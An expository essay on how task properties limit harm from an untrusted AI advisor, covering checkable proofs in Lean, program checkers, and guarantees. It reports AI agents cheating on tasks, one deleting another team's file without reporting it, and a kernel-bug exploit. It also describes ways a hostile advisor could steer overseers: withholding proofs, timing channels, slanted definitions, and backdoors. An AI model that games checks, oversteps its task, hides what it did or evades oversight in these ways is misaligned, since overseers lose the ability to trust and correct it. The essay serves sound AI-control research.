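# Which properties of a task limit the harm an untrusted AI advisor can do

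## An untrusted advisor and two kinds of assumption

An AI advisor answers questions or recommends actions while someone else makes the decisions. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people report following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it. *Tailored to you* (2026) brings together this and other results on advice-seeking. Hardly anyone who follows the advice can verify the system's goals. Training shapes an AI system's behaviour without producing a readable list of its goals, and a system with bad goals could give good answers for as long as doing so served those goals.

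One way to deal with an untrusted advisor is to study it until we trust it. Another is to assume nothing about its aims and look at the task instead. Multiplying the factors exposes a wrong factorisation within a second, whoever proposed it. The harm from a bad pension reform may take twenty years to appear, and even then economists will argue about the cause. An advisor that could do almost no damage when factoring a number could therefore do a great deal when advising on pensions.

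### Harm and the baseline

The model has four steps. An overseer (the person or institution making a decision) asks a question, the advisor answers, the overseer acts, and an outcome follows. The overseer also has some information of their own. Nothing restricts the advisor, which may be helpful, careless or trying to cause the worst outcome it can.

Harm is how much worse the overseer does with the advice than by acting on their own information alone. It differs from the shortfall, which is how much worse the overseer does than with a perfectly helpful advisor. An invented clinic shows the difference. Of its patients, 30% have a certain illness. Treatment is worth 10 points to an ill patient and costs a healthy one 5, and leaving a patient alone scores 0. Treating everybody would average 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 points, so a clinic that knows nothing more treats nobody and scores 0. That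 is its baseline. If it then obeys an advisor on every patient, its average depends on how the advisor behaves:

| The advisor's recommendations | Average score per patient | Harm | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Right for 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy | 1.7 | −1.7 | 1.3 |
| Always "do not treat" | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A coin flip | −0.25 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Always wrong | −3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

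Negative harm is a benefit. An advisor that always answers "do not treat" does no harm, because the clinic would have treated nobody without an advisor. But the clinic misses the 3 points a perfect advisor would have brought.

The clinic can avoid any harm from the advisor by ignoring it. But it cannot guarantee a gain on any task, because an advisor with arbitrary aims can give everyone the same uninformative answer. The useful question is therefore how far a task lets the overseer benefit from good advice while capping the loss from bad advice.

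### Assumptions about the task and about the advisor

An environmental assumption is a condition on the task or the world, such as "no single decision can do much harm". An agent assumption is a condition on the advisor, such as "it is trying to help". The contrast comes from a discussion between two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, under Christiano's 2021 post on low-stakes alignment. Christiano had proposed to work first on situations where no small number of an AI system's decisions matters much, so that its developers can correct bad behaviour by retraining before the damage adds up. Shah at first saw nothing special in that choice. He suggested that one could get a similarly clean problem by assuming that the system is trying to optimise the true reward function, the correct measure of what people want from it.

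Christiano objected that this alternative has no clear meaning. Several readings of a goal may fit every training example but differ on a new input, and it is unclear which one the system must pursue to count as "trying". An advisor trained on adult patients and then asked about a child would raise this problem. Shah answered that he had in mind a reward function covering every possible state of the world, which leaves only one correct reading. Christiano thought that idealisation was even riskier.

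They did agree with Shah's remark that low stakes are an assumption about an input to the problem, while good intentions are an assumption about its output. Researchers take the world as given but have to produce the AI system, so assuming that it has good aims may assume away their work. Christiano said this might be the main reason he liked his own assumption, low stakes, since it is hard to exploit unfairly. Someone free to design the system can unintentionally drift towards designs for which "it is trying to help" is least realistic, because the assumption makes up for whatever each design lacks. Assuming a limit on the harm from any one decision leaves less room for this drift.

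Christiano conceded that his formal measure of the stakes depends partly on the training procedure, so a designer could still cheat a little. Another commenter wondered whether taking low stakes as fixed might favour training methods that raise them in practice. Advice has the same problem. A limit of $10,000 per trade is a fact about the task as long as a bank's software enforces it, but if the advisor can persuade a manager to lift the limit, the guarantee depends on the manager.

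*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) shows how strong an assumption about the agent an overseer needs when the task itself does nothing to limit harm. Dworczak and Smolin model an overseer who cannot verify answers at all. The advisor reports truthfully with a known probability and otherwise sends whatever message hurts most. They measure success against the overseer's own information, as here, and find that for a true-or-false question the overseer should ignore the advisor unless the probability of truthfulness exceeds one half. In the clinic, the threshold is slightly higher. Obeying an advisor that is either always right or always wrong beats treating nobody only if the chance that it is always right exceeds 3.5/6.5, or about 54%.

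An overseer could look for such a number in existing measurements of how AI systems behave, but these vary enormously. The security company Gray Swan runs AI agents through ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat, for instance by tampering with the scoring. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs with cheating for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The developer's name is a poor guide to the rate, since two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and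 finished without reporting the deletion.

These agents were carrying out tasks, and cheating on a task is quite different from giving hostile advice. But "it does the job honestly" is a common agent assumption, and here its truth depends on which model is used. It also depends on how the agents around it behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An overseer who relied on the 2% rate would have badly underestimated cheating by the same models when they had a cheating neighbour. Even a low average rate does not limit what an advisor does on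 the one occasion that matters to it.

### When free advice cannot hurt

A well-known result in decision theory is that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it properly, which seems to make worry about an untrusted advisor unnecessary. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a general way to rank sources of information. In the plain version in QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, one signal is at least as informative as another if every Bayesian decision maker can do at least as well with it. (A Bayesian revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory and then picks the action with the best expected payoff.) This holds exactly when adding randomness to the first signal can produce the second. An overseer who has the advisor's answer as well as their own information can ignore the answer, so the combination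 ranks at least as high as their own information alone.

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to an equally valid one based on less. The proof reduces to two lines, in which P(m) is the probability of hearing message m and E[u(a) | m] is the expected payoff of action a given that message.

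Without the advice: max over a of Σ P(m) · E[u(a) | m]

With the advice: Σ P(m) · max over a of E[u(a) | m]

In the first line, the overseer picks one action and keeps it whatever the message is. In the second, they pick the best action for each message. They could still pick the same action every time, so the second line is never smaller than the first. It is strictly larger if switching to a different action would be better for some message.

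The probabilities in Good's proof are the overseer's own, so the inequality holds by the overseer's own estimate even when the advisor is fooling them. Suppose the clinic believes that its advisor is right 80% of the time, but the advisor is always wrong. The clinic expects to gain 1.7 points per patient and instead loses 3.5. Had it known the truth, it would have done the opposite of each recommendation and gained the full 3. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes two related arguments that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave earlier, in 1931. In one of them, the better-informed bettor actually ends up at least as well off, but Hosiasson had to assume that the bettor's probabilities equal the actual frequencies. Nobody is entitled to make that assumption about advice from a system with unknown aims.

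Even someone with correct beliefs about the advisor would still have to evaluate what it says. They may know that a source is weak and overreact to it anyway, especially when the answer is forty pages of fluent prose. A clinic that obeys a coin flip loses a quarter of a point per patient, even though the coin has no aims. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves that, among updating rules that systematically distort beliefs, only Bayes' law ensures that more information never hurts and sometimes helps. Under any other rule in that class, extra information either does harm in some decision or never helps. The person using the rule may still think the information is valuable, which makes the failure hard for them to notice.

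The proof also assumes that hearing the answer changes only what the overseer believes. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* collects cases where this assumption fails. In the simplest, a reader learns from a plot summary who the villain is and no longer enjoys the novel. In a stranger one, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes with money according to whether the chooser would look out of the window first, and looking leads to the smaller prize. Wheeler reports the usual Bayesian reply, that learning has a hidden downside in such cases and the theorem covers only information without one. That reply defends the theorem, but an overseer would still suffer the downside.

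Such harm arises most often because other people hear the advice too. Suppose one farmer harvests ten tonnes in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and another farmer does the reverse. Before the season, they would agree to share their harvests so that each is sure of five tonnes. But if a perfect weather forecast becomes public before they sign, the farmer who expects a good year has no reason to sign, and both lose the chance to insure themselves. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, and it can occur even when the public information is honest and correct. Advice can also help an opponent, as when a report of a software flaw reaches attackers as well as the people who must repair it.

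### Three kinds of promise

Since the benchmark depends on beliefs that an overseer of an untrusted advisor cannot have, the useful guarantees are those that hold without them. A worst-case guarantee is a bound on harm that holds whatever the advisor does. The clinic already has a crude one. If it follows every recommendation, it can lose at most 3.5 points per patient, because 70% of patients are healthy and treating a healthy one loses 5. If it agrees to treat no more than one patient in ten on the advisor's word, its maximum loss falls to 0.5 and its maximum gain falls from 3 to 1. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study limits of this sort and also keep the best case and the worst case separate. Neither of the clinic's bounds requires an assumption about the advisor, but the bound of 3.5 requires both the 70% and the loss of 5 to be correct, while the bound of 0.5 requires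 only the loss of 5 to be correct.

Soundness is a property of checkers, the trusted procedures that accept or reject an answer. A checker is sound if it never, or almost never, accepts a wrong answer. Suppose an advisor says that 8,051 is 83 times 97. The overseer multiplies, gets 8,051, and can accept the factorisation even if the advisor is hostile. Ten test cases are not a sound checker for a sorting program, because the program can pass all ten and still fail on another list. Soundness does not give the advisor a reason to answer. A checker that rejected everything would be sound, but it would leave the overseer at the baseline, with no harm done and the whole shortfall remaining.

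Regret is the total gap between what a series of decisions achieved and what a reference policy would have achieved. Suppose an advisor sets a bakery's daily order for 400 days and the bakery earns $19,800, when repeating last week's orders would have earned $20,000. The regret against that policy is $200, or 50 cents a day. If regret grows only with the square root of the number of days, it doubles to $400 after 1,600 days, and the average daily loss halves to 25 cents. Regret measures accumulated harm if the reference policy is acting without advice, and accumulated shortfall if it is following an ideal advisor. Christiano's low-stakes goal is to bound regret relative to an ideal advisor.

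### Five tasks

The properties that decide which of these promises an overseer can have are whether anyone can check the answer, how much one decision can cost, how soon a mistake shows, whether it can be undone, and what the overseer knew beforehand. They come in very different mixtures:

- Formal proofs: a small program can check every step, which leaves the question of whether the statement it checked is the one the overseer meant.
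- Code: tests and specifications catch some errors, and the rest depends on what the running program is able to touch.
- Forecasts: events settle the answer, sometimes years after people have acted on it.
- Medical advice: base rates are often available and single errors can be permanent, so a lot hangs on how well a human reviewer spots them.
- Policy recommendations: cases are few, there is seldom a control group, and people disagree about what would count as success.

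## Formal proofs: answers a small program can check

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, and a reader can miss a gap or give a fluent argument too much credit. A formal proof spells out every step in a language with fixed rules, so that a computer can check it without knowing anything about the subject. One such language is Lean. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving programs correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). With an untrusted advisor, the procedure goes like this:

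1. The overseer writes a statement in Lean, for example that there are infinitely many primes.
2. The advisor sends what it presents as a proof.
3. Lean's kernel, a small program that the overseer trusts, checks each inference against the rules. From "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", the rules allow "12 is even" and nothing about 13.
4. The kernel returns "accepted" if every step is valid and the last one yields the overseer's statement. Otherwise it returns "rejected". The overseer can delete the proof unread.

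Such a checker can be very short. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points to a 300-line Python checker for another proof language, MetaMath.

The advisor's aims don't affect the verdict, which depends only on the text of the proof. To convince the overseer of a false statement, a hostile advisor would need a proof of it that passes every check. If the rules are sound and the kernel applies them correctly, no such proof exists, so even a more intelligent advisor could not find one.

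### Certificates

The same arrangement works for every problem whose solutions are short and quick to check. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. A yes-or-no question about an input x belongs to NP if there is a fast checking procedure V with two properties:

- If the true answer is yes, some short text w makes V(x, w) accept.
- If the true answer is no, V(x, w) rejects for every w.

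"Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. "Short" means the length of w, which is called a certificate, is limited in the same way. The second property, soundness, is a worst-case guarantee because it holds for every w.

Finding a factor of 1,000,009 between 2 and 500 by trying the primes in order takes 62 divisions. If an advisor sends 293, the checker needs only one division, which gives 3,413 with no remainder. If the advisor sends 297 instead, the division leaves a remainder of 10 and the checker rejects it. The gap between the work of finding a factor and the work of checking one widens rapidly as the numbers get longer.

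Factoring is unusual because a "no" answer has a certificate too. Suppose the question is whether 1,000,009 has a factor between 2 and 200. The advisor sends the complete list of prime factors, 293 and 3,413. The checker confirms that both are prime and that their product is 1,000,009. Any other factor greater than 1 must be a product of these primes, so there is none in the range. Most problems in NP have no known short certificate for a "no". A delivery route of 900 km proves that a route under 1,000 km exists, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove in general that no such route exists.

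If proofs are limited in length, whether a statement has a proof is a question with a certificate. For example, if the question is "Does this statement have a proof of at most a million lines?", the certificate is the proof.

### What an advisor can still do

When the checker rejects an answer, the statement may be false, the advisor may have failed to find a proof, or it may have found one and withheld it. An overseer who then falls back on their own information loses only the time spent asking. But an overseer who treats the lack of a proof as evidence lets the advisor influence their decisions. Suppose the overseer asks for proofs of 20 statements, all of them true, and chooses the next research project according to which proofs arrive. By choosing which proofs to withhold, the advisor can produce any of 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of accepted and rejected statements, even though the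 checker never accepts a false one.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, an online essay about getting useful work out of a hostile AI, treats this as a possibly fatal obstacle. One remedy it proposes is for the overseer to decide in advance which question will follow each response. The AI could also send a message through how long it takes to answer, so the overseer should wait a fixed time before releasing any result.

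The advisor can convey more to people who read the certificate than to people who see only the checker's verdict. A theorem has infinitely many valid proofs, and the advisor chooses which one people see. A number has only one correct list of prime factors in increasing order, so there the advisor has no such choice.

### Misstated theorems

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what the overseer intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. An advisor asked to prove it would fail, which is harmless, but one asked to *refute* it would succeed at once, and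 a careless overseer would conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

An expert spots that slip in seconds. Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed library of mathematics, does not yet contain. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib when Xena described it in November 2026. By then, the company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library that AI wrote, determine what the formal statement of that theorem means. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

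According to the same post, the fact that Axiom's system managed to prove Axiom's statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for accidental errors, since a random slip in one definition would probably make such a delicate theorem false and therefore unprovable. It fails for deliberate errors, because an advisor that supplies both the definitions and the proof can choose definitions that make the theorem easy. Treating the proof as evidence for the statement is therefore an agent assumption, which the overseer can avoid only by reading the definitions or getting them from someone else.

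Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the advertised theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever a paper came with code would have been wrong about one theorem in eight.

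The written argument can also differ from the formal one. OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came with both a written proof and a formal proof in Lean. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof that solutions can blow up, meaning that they stop being smooth after a finite time. They also prove that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve. That theorem concerns methods that would work on every possible text, so an expert can still read one particular statement. An overseer who only needs to know whether the formal statement is true can ignore a mismatch between the two proofs, but the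 mismatch matters to anyone who hopes to reuse the written argument.

### Flaws in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found an exception. Kumar's proof was invalid, even though the file contained no admitted gaps and both Lean's official kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it.

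De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel skipped a check on one kind of definition. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which every statement follows, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. Nanoda did make the missing check, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The proof happened to exploit both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

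Two checkers protect well against accidents, because a random error is unlikely to get past both. But an advisor that searches for a weakness needs only one text that both accept. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubted in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the second checker adds much. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an unsound proof that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared the practice to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too, and added that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs. Two days later de Moura had some evidence in favour of a second checker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel for further mistakes, and nanoda caught every one he found. These bugs were found by a deliberate search, so they do not quite answer Paulson's point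 about history, but they suggest that a second checker makes an attack considerably harder.

The exploit worked only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that turns readable proofs into detailed ones. Some users proposed blocking that route, but Lean's developers rejected the idea. De Moura objected that soundness must not depend on an untrusted component never building something bad. An attacker can get around such a block by writing the compiled files directly.

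A more thorough remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking procedure can never accept a proof of "False". The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still introduce an error, so the developers also translated con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same procedure. The same compiler error is unlikely to occur in both versions.

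Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, and the official kernel checked that proof. We therefore still have to trust the official kernel for this one proof, and a person still has to read the correctness theorem's statement. That requires much less trust than relying on the official kernel to check every proof an AI might send. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

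### Auditing the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, and therefore how regularly the primes are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. It took a day to confirm, and nobody could have read it in that time. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what people checked instead.

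Neither Alpöge nor Claude had to supply the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll had published it sixteen months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and it was already part of Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Volunteers then wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

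Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the mechanical checks. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a library with altered definitions. A Lean proof can add its own axioms, which could include the Riemann hypothesis itself, but these theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several kernels, including con-leche and nanoda, accepted the complete proof, and nanoda took less than 28 minutes.

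A Lean file is also a program, and running it can do things besides prove theorems. The Xena post reports examining Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, at Anthropic's request, in an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all of one's files. The checkers for the Riemann proof worked on an export that could not execute anything. Without such precautions, the advisor's output can do more than produce a verdict, and the argument that the advisor's aims don't matter no longer holds.

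### Reading the Poincaré statement

Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that can be matched to the four-dimensional sphere by continuous stretching can also be matched to it smoothly, without corners or creases in either direction. The model constructed a space that has the first kind of matching but not the second. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a public build in which Lean accepted the proof, with the standard axioms and no steps assumed without proof.

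The code runs to 327,902 lines, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), but a person has to read only a short part of it. That part is the negation of a statement adapted from Mathlib. The statement being negated is roughly that every smooth four-dimensional manifold that is Hausdorff and homotopy equivalent to the four-sphere is smoothly equivalent to it. A reader has to check whether each condition belongs there.

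"Hausdorff" means that any two points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. If the statement omitted this condition, odd branching spaces would refute the conjecture without revealing anything about spheres. "Homotopy equivalent" is a looser relation than continuous matching, but it allows no extra counterexamples here, because Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that a four-dimensional manifold homotopy equivalent to the sphere also matches it continuously. The statement also doesn't require the space to be compact (roughly, closed up on itself like a sphere), and a reader needs to know that compactness follows from the other conditions.

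Go Check Yourself also lists the intermediate definitions inside the proof as still to be inspected. They matter for understanding the argument, but they do not affect the truth of the result as long as the final statement uses only Mathlib's terms. A bad intermediate definition can make a proof fail, but it cannot make a sound kernel accept a false conclusion.

The checker's acceptance covers only this theorem. OpenAI's six papers also contain results that the Lean theorem leaves out, including that there are infinitely many such spheres. The lead paper distinguishes the new spaces by a different method from the one in the Lean proof, building on invariants that Kim Morrison helped to invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) noted that this method had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", and started a project to write one.

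### Safe but useless?

The strictest form of the design is called the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, after the standard axioms of set theory. It comes at the end of an imagined conversation in which Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do damage. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, and he replies that it can manipulate the people who read its answers. She limits its answers to a few bits saying which of two policies is better, and he replies that even this choice could steer the world towards a hostile AI. Finally, she has it prove theorems that people chose beforehand. A verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it.

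Bob grants that this might work, but says that it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and he asks how that would save the world. Bob speaks as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI alignment. He says that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead with such a box, but his own would have gained perhaps a month, because most of the work in his field is thinking up the theorems. When Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems too, he fears that it would slip in a dangerous idea with them.

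Alice's example has since come true, but that doesn't answer Bob's objection, because he doubted the value of the answer, not an AI's ability to find it. What happened next supports him in another way, because nobody burned the proof. In remarks reprinted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), Sutherland said that much work remained to understand its details and that he could not wait to begin. Mathematicians want the ideas in a proof at least as much as the verdict, so they open the channel that Alice had closed. The guarantee still covers the truth of the theorem, but not whatever else people take from 17 million lines that an AI wrote.

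Some readers think Bob gave up too early. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives 20 uses, from an encryption scheme that quantum computers cannot break to the best possible design for an AI chip. But the list's oracle accepts questions in ordinary mathematical language and writes the formal specification itself. An untrusted oracle would then choose the statement as well as the proof, which removes the protection that made the design safe. Several commenters objected that a theorem prover normally starts from a formal statement, and that many items on the list have none. The list's author replied that the list was never meant to be practical and estimated that there were two or three realistic uses in the near term.

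Other items can be stated formally, but the formal version misses their purpose. One is finding the stock-trading algorithm with the highest returns on past data. A checker could confirm those returns, but the algorithm might still lose money in the future. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* lists more plausible tasks, such as designing hardware that meets a given specification and finding software vulnerabilities. It too says the main obstacle for the larger problems is that they lack a mathematical definition.

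### Proofs about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro are far more ambitious. They want powerful AI systems to prove that every program they write and every action they recommend is safe, and they want hardware that won't operate without such a proof. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would produce nothing until it had verified a proof that the product is safe. For the reasons given above, the check would work whatever the aims of the AI that wrote the proof. They argue that no other approach can guarantee control, and that the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled".

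Their plan depends on that last claim. A kernel can confirm that a molecule is harmless according to a model of the human body, but the conclusion applies to actual bodies only as far as the model is right. Establishing that takes experiments, not a theorem, and a hostile designer would look for molecules whose effects the model gets wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro say that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and they propose to start with easier ones, like computer security. They also want people to keep writing the specifications, with advanced AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. But writing specifications is the one step that the kernel cannot check, so an untrusted helper could do the most damage there.

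One of their examples illustrates the gap. For 15 years, they note, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the missiles would launch only after someone entered the correct code could have been valid the whole time.

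## Checking and correcting answers by asking further questions

Many answers come without a proof, a list of factors, or anything similar to check. If a program multiplies two huge numbers, it returns only the product, and redoing the multiplication would defeat the purpose of asking. But an overseer can ask the program more questions and check whether its answers are consistent. This works when the correct answers to different questions are related. For instance, 7 × 12 has to equal 7 × 5 plus 7 × 7.

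Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced the program checker. Let f be the correct function and P a program that is supposed to compute it. A checker for f is a fast procedure that makes random choices and can run P on inputs of its own choosing. As Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, state the definition, it must meet two conditions for every P:

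- If P is right on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 2/3, whichever input x the overseer asks about.
- If P is wrong on x, the checker outputs "incorrect" with probability at least 2/3.

Repeating the check and taking the majority verdict brings both probabilities as close to 1 as the overseer wants. When P is right on x but wrong on another input, the checker may give either verdict, so it can reject a correct answer.

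### Correcting a faulty program

A checker can only accept or reject an answer, but Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990) showed in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* that for some functions an overseer can recover the right answer from a program that gets it wrong.

Take the numbers from 0 to 100, with arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 100, and let f(x) = 37x. Suppose P is right everywhere except at 20, where it always outputs 5 instead of 33. That is an error on one input in 101, or just under 1%, but 20 happens to be the input the overseer cares about. The overseer does the following:

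1. Draw a number r at random from 0 to 100, say 64.
2. Ask for P(20 + 64), which is 78, and for P(64), which is 45.
3. Subtract. The result is 33, the correct value of f(20).

This works because f is linear, so f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). Since r is equally likely to be any number in the range, so is x + r. If P is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two questions has a 1% chance of using one of those inputs, and a run fails at most 2% of the time. In the example, only r = 0 and r = 20 cause a failure. The overseer runs the procedure five times with a new r each time and takes the majority answer. A wrong majority requires at least three failures, which happens less than once in 10,000 tries, whereas P still outputs 5 every time it is asked about 20 directly.

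The method also works for multiplying large numbers and matrices. In *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, Warmbrand (2003) works through modular multiplication, where results wrap around at a fixed number. The overseer randomly splits each factor into two parts that add up to it, asks the program for the four products of those parts, and adds them. If the program is wrong on at most 1 in 16 pairs of inputs, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time. If the overseer repeats this 56 times, the most common total is correct with 99% confidence.

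The overseer also has to know that the error rate is low, and can estimate it without an answer key. One test draws two random inputs and checks whether P(a + b) = P(a) + P(b). A program that always outputs 0 would pass, so a second test checks that raising the input by 1 raises the output by the right amount (37 in the example). For multiplication with wrap-around, about 6,900 rounds of the first test and 192 of the second are enough to reject, with 99% confidence, any program that is wrong on at least a sixteenth of inputs. The same procedure passes programs that are wrong on no more than one input in 864. Programs with error rates between these limits may pass or fail.

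### Random self-reducibility

This method relies on random self-reducibility, which Feigenbaum and Fortnow define roughly as follows in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*: a function f is random self-reducible if anyone can quickly compute f(x) from the values of f at several random inputs, each drawn from a distribution that depends only on the length of x. The questions together may reveal x, as 84 and 64 reveal 20, but no single question does. Planting a fault at a particular x therefore gives no advantage, and an input where P fails is no harder for the overseer than any other.

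Linear functions are the simplest case. For a quadratic function g, three questions are enough:

g(x) = 3g(x + r) − 3g(x + 2r) + g(x + 3r)

A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 questions, at different points on a random line through x. This works even for some extremely hard problems, such as computing the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign turned into a plus. Computing the permanent is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems with short certificates. But the permanent is a polynomial, so a program that computes it correctly for nearly all matrices can be used to compute it for any matrix.

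Other hard problems probably lack the property. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that no NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP) has a random self-reduction in which the overseer chooses all the questions in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. The hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes with NP near the bottom, and most complexity theorists expect the classes to keep getting larger without end.

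The proof turns such a reduction into a way of proving "no" answers. Suppose the overseer knows what share of the random questions should have the answer "yes", and demands a certificate for each "yes". An advisor that wrongly answers "no" too often will supply noticeably too few certificates. If an NP-complete problem had such a reduction, "no" answers would become so easy to prove that the hierarchy would collapse. So an overseer who asks whether a delivery route under 1,000 km exists can check a "yes" from the route itself, but should not expect to correct a false "no" by asking about other, random maps. The theorem does not rule out reductions in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

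Even a checkable function may be impossible to correct. Mori and Itoh proved this assuming that one-way permutations exist, which are ways of scrambling data that are easy to carry out but infeasible to undo. Their example adds a third part to each input and makes the question hard only when that part is all zeros. If each part has 20 digits, fewer than one in a million inputs are hard. A program can output "yes" on every hard input without working out the answer and still be almost perfectly accurate on average. Correcting it would mean solving the hard cases without help. An overseer would face the same problem with an advisor whose record consists of routine questions, if the overseer needed an answer to a rare kind of question that the routine ones don't help to answer.

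### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to remove backdoors from a model without having to find them. Backdoors are planted faults triggered by inputs the attacker chooses. In the paper's example, a tax authority buys a model that flags fraudulent returns with 90% accuracy, but the supplier has hidden in it a list of favoured people whose returns the model always passes. Earlier work had shown that a supplier can hide some backdoors so well that finding them would require breaking standard encryption.

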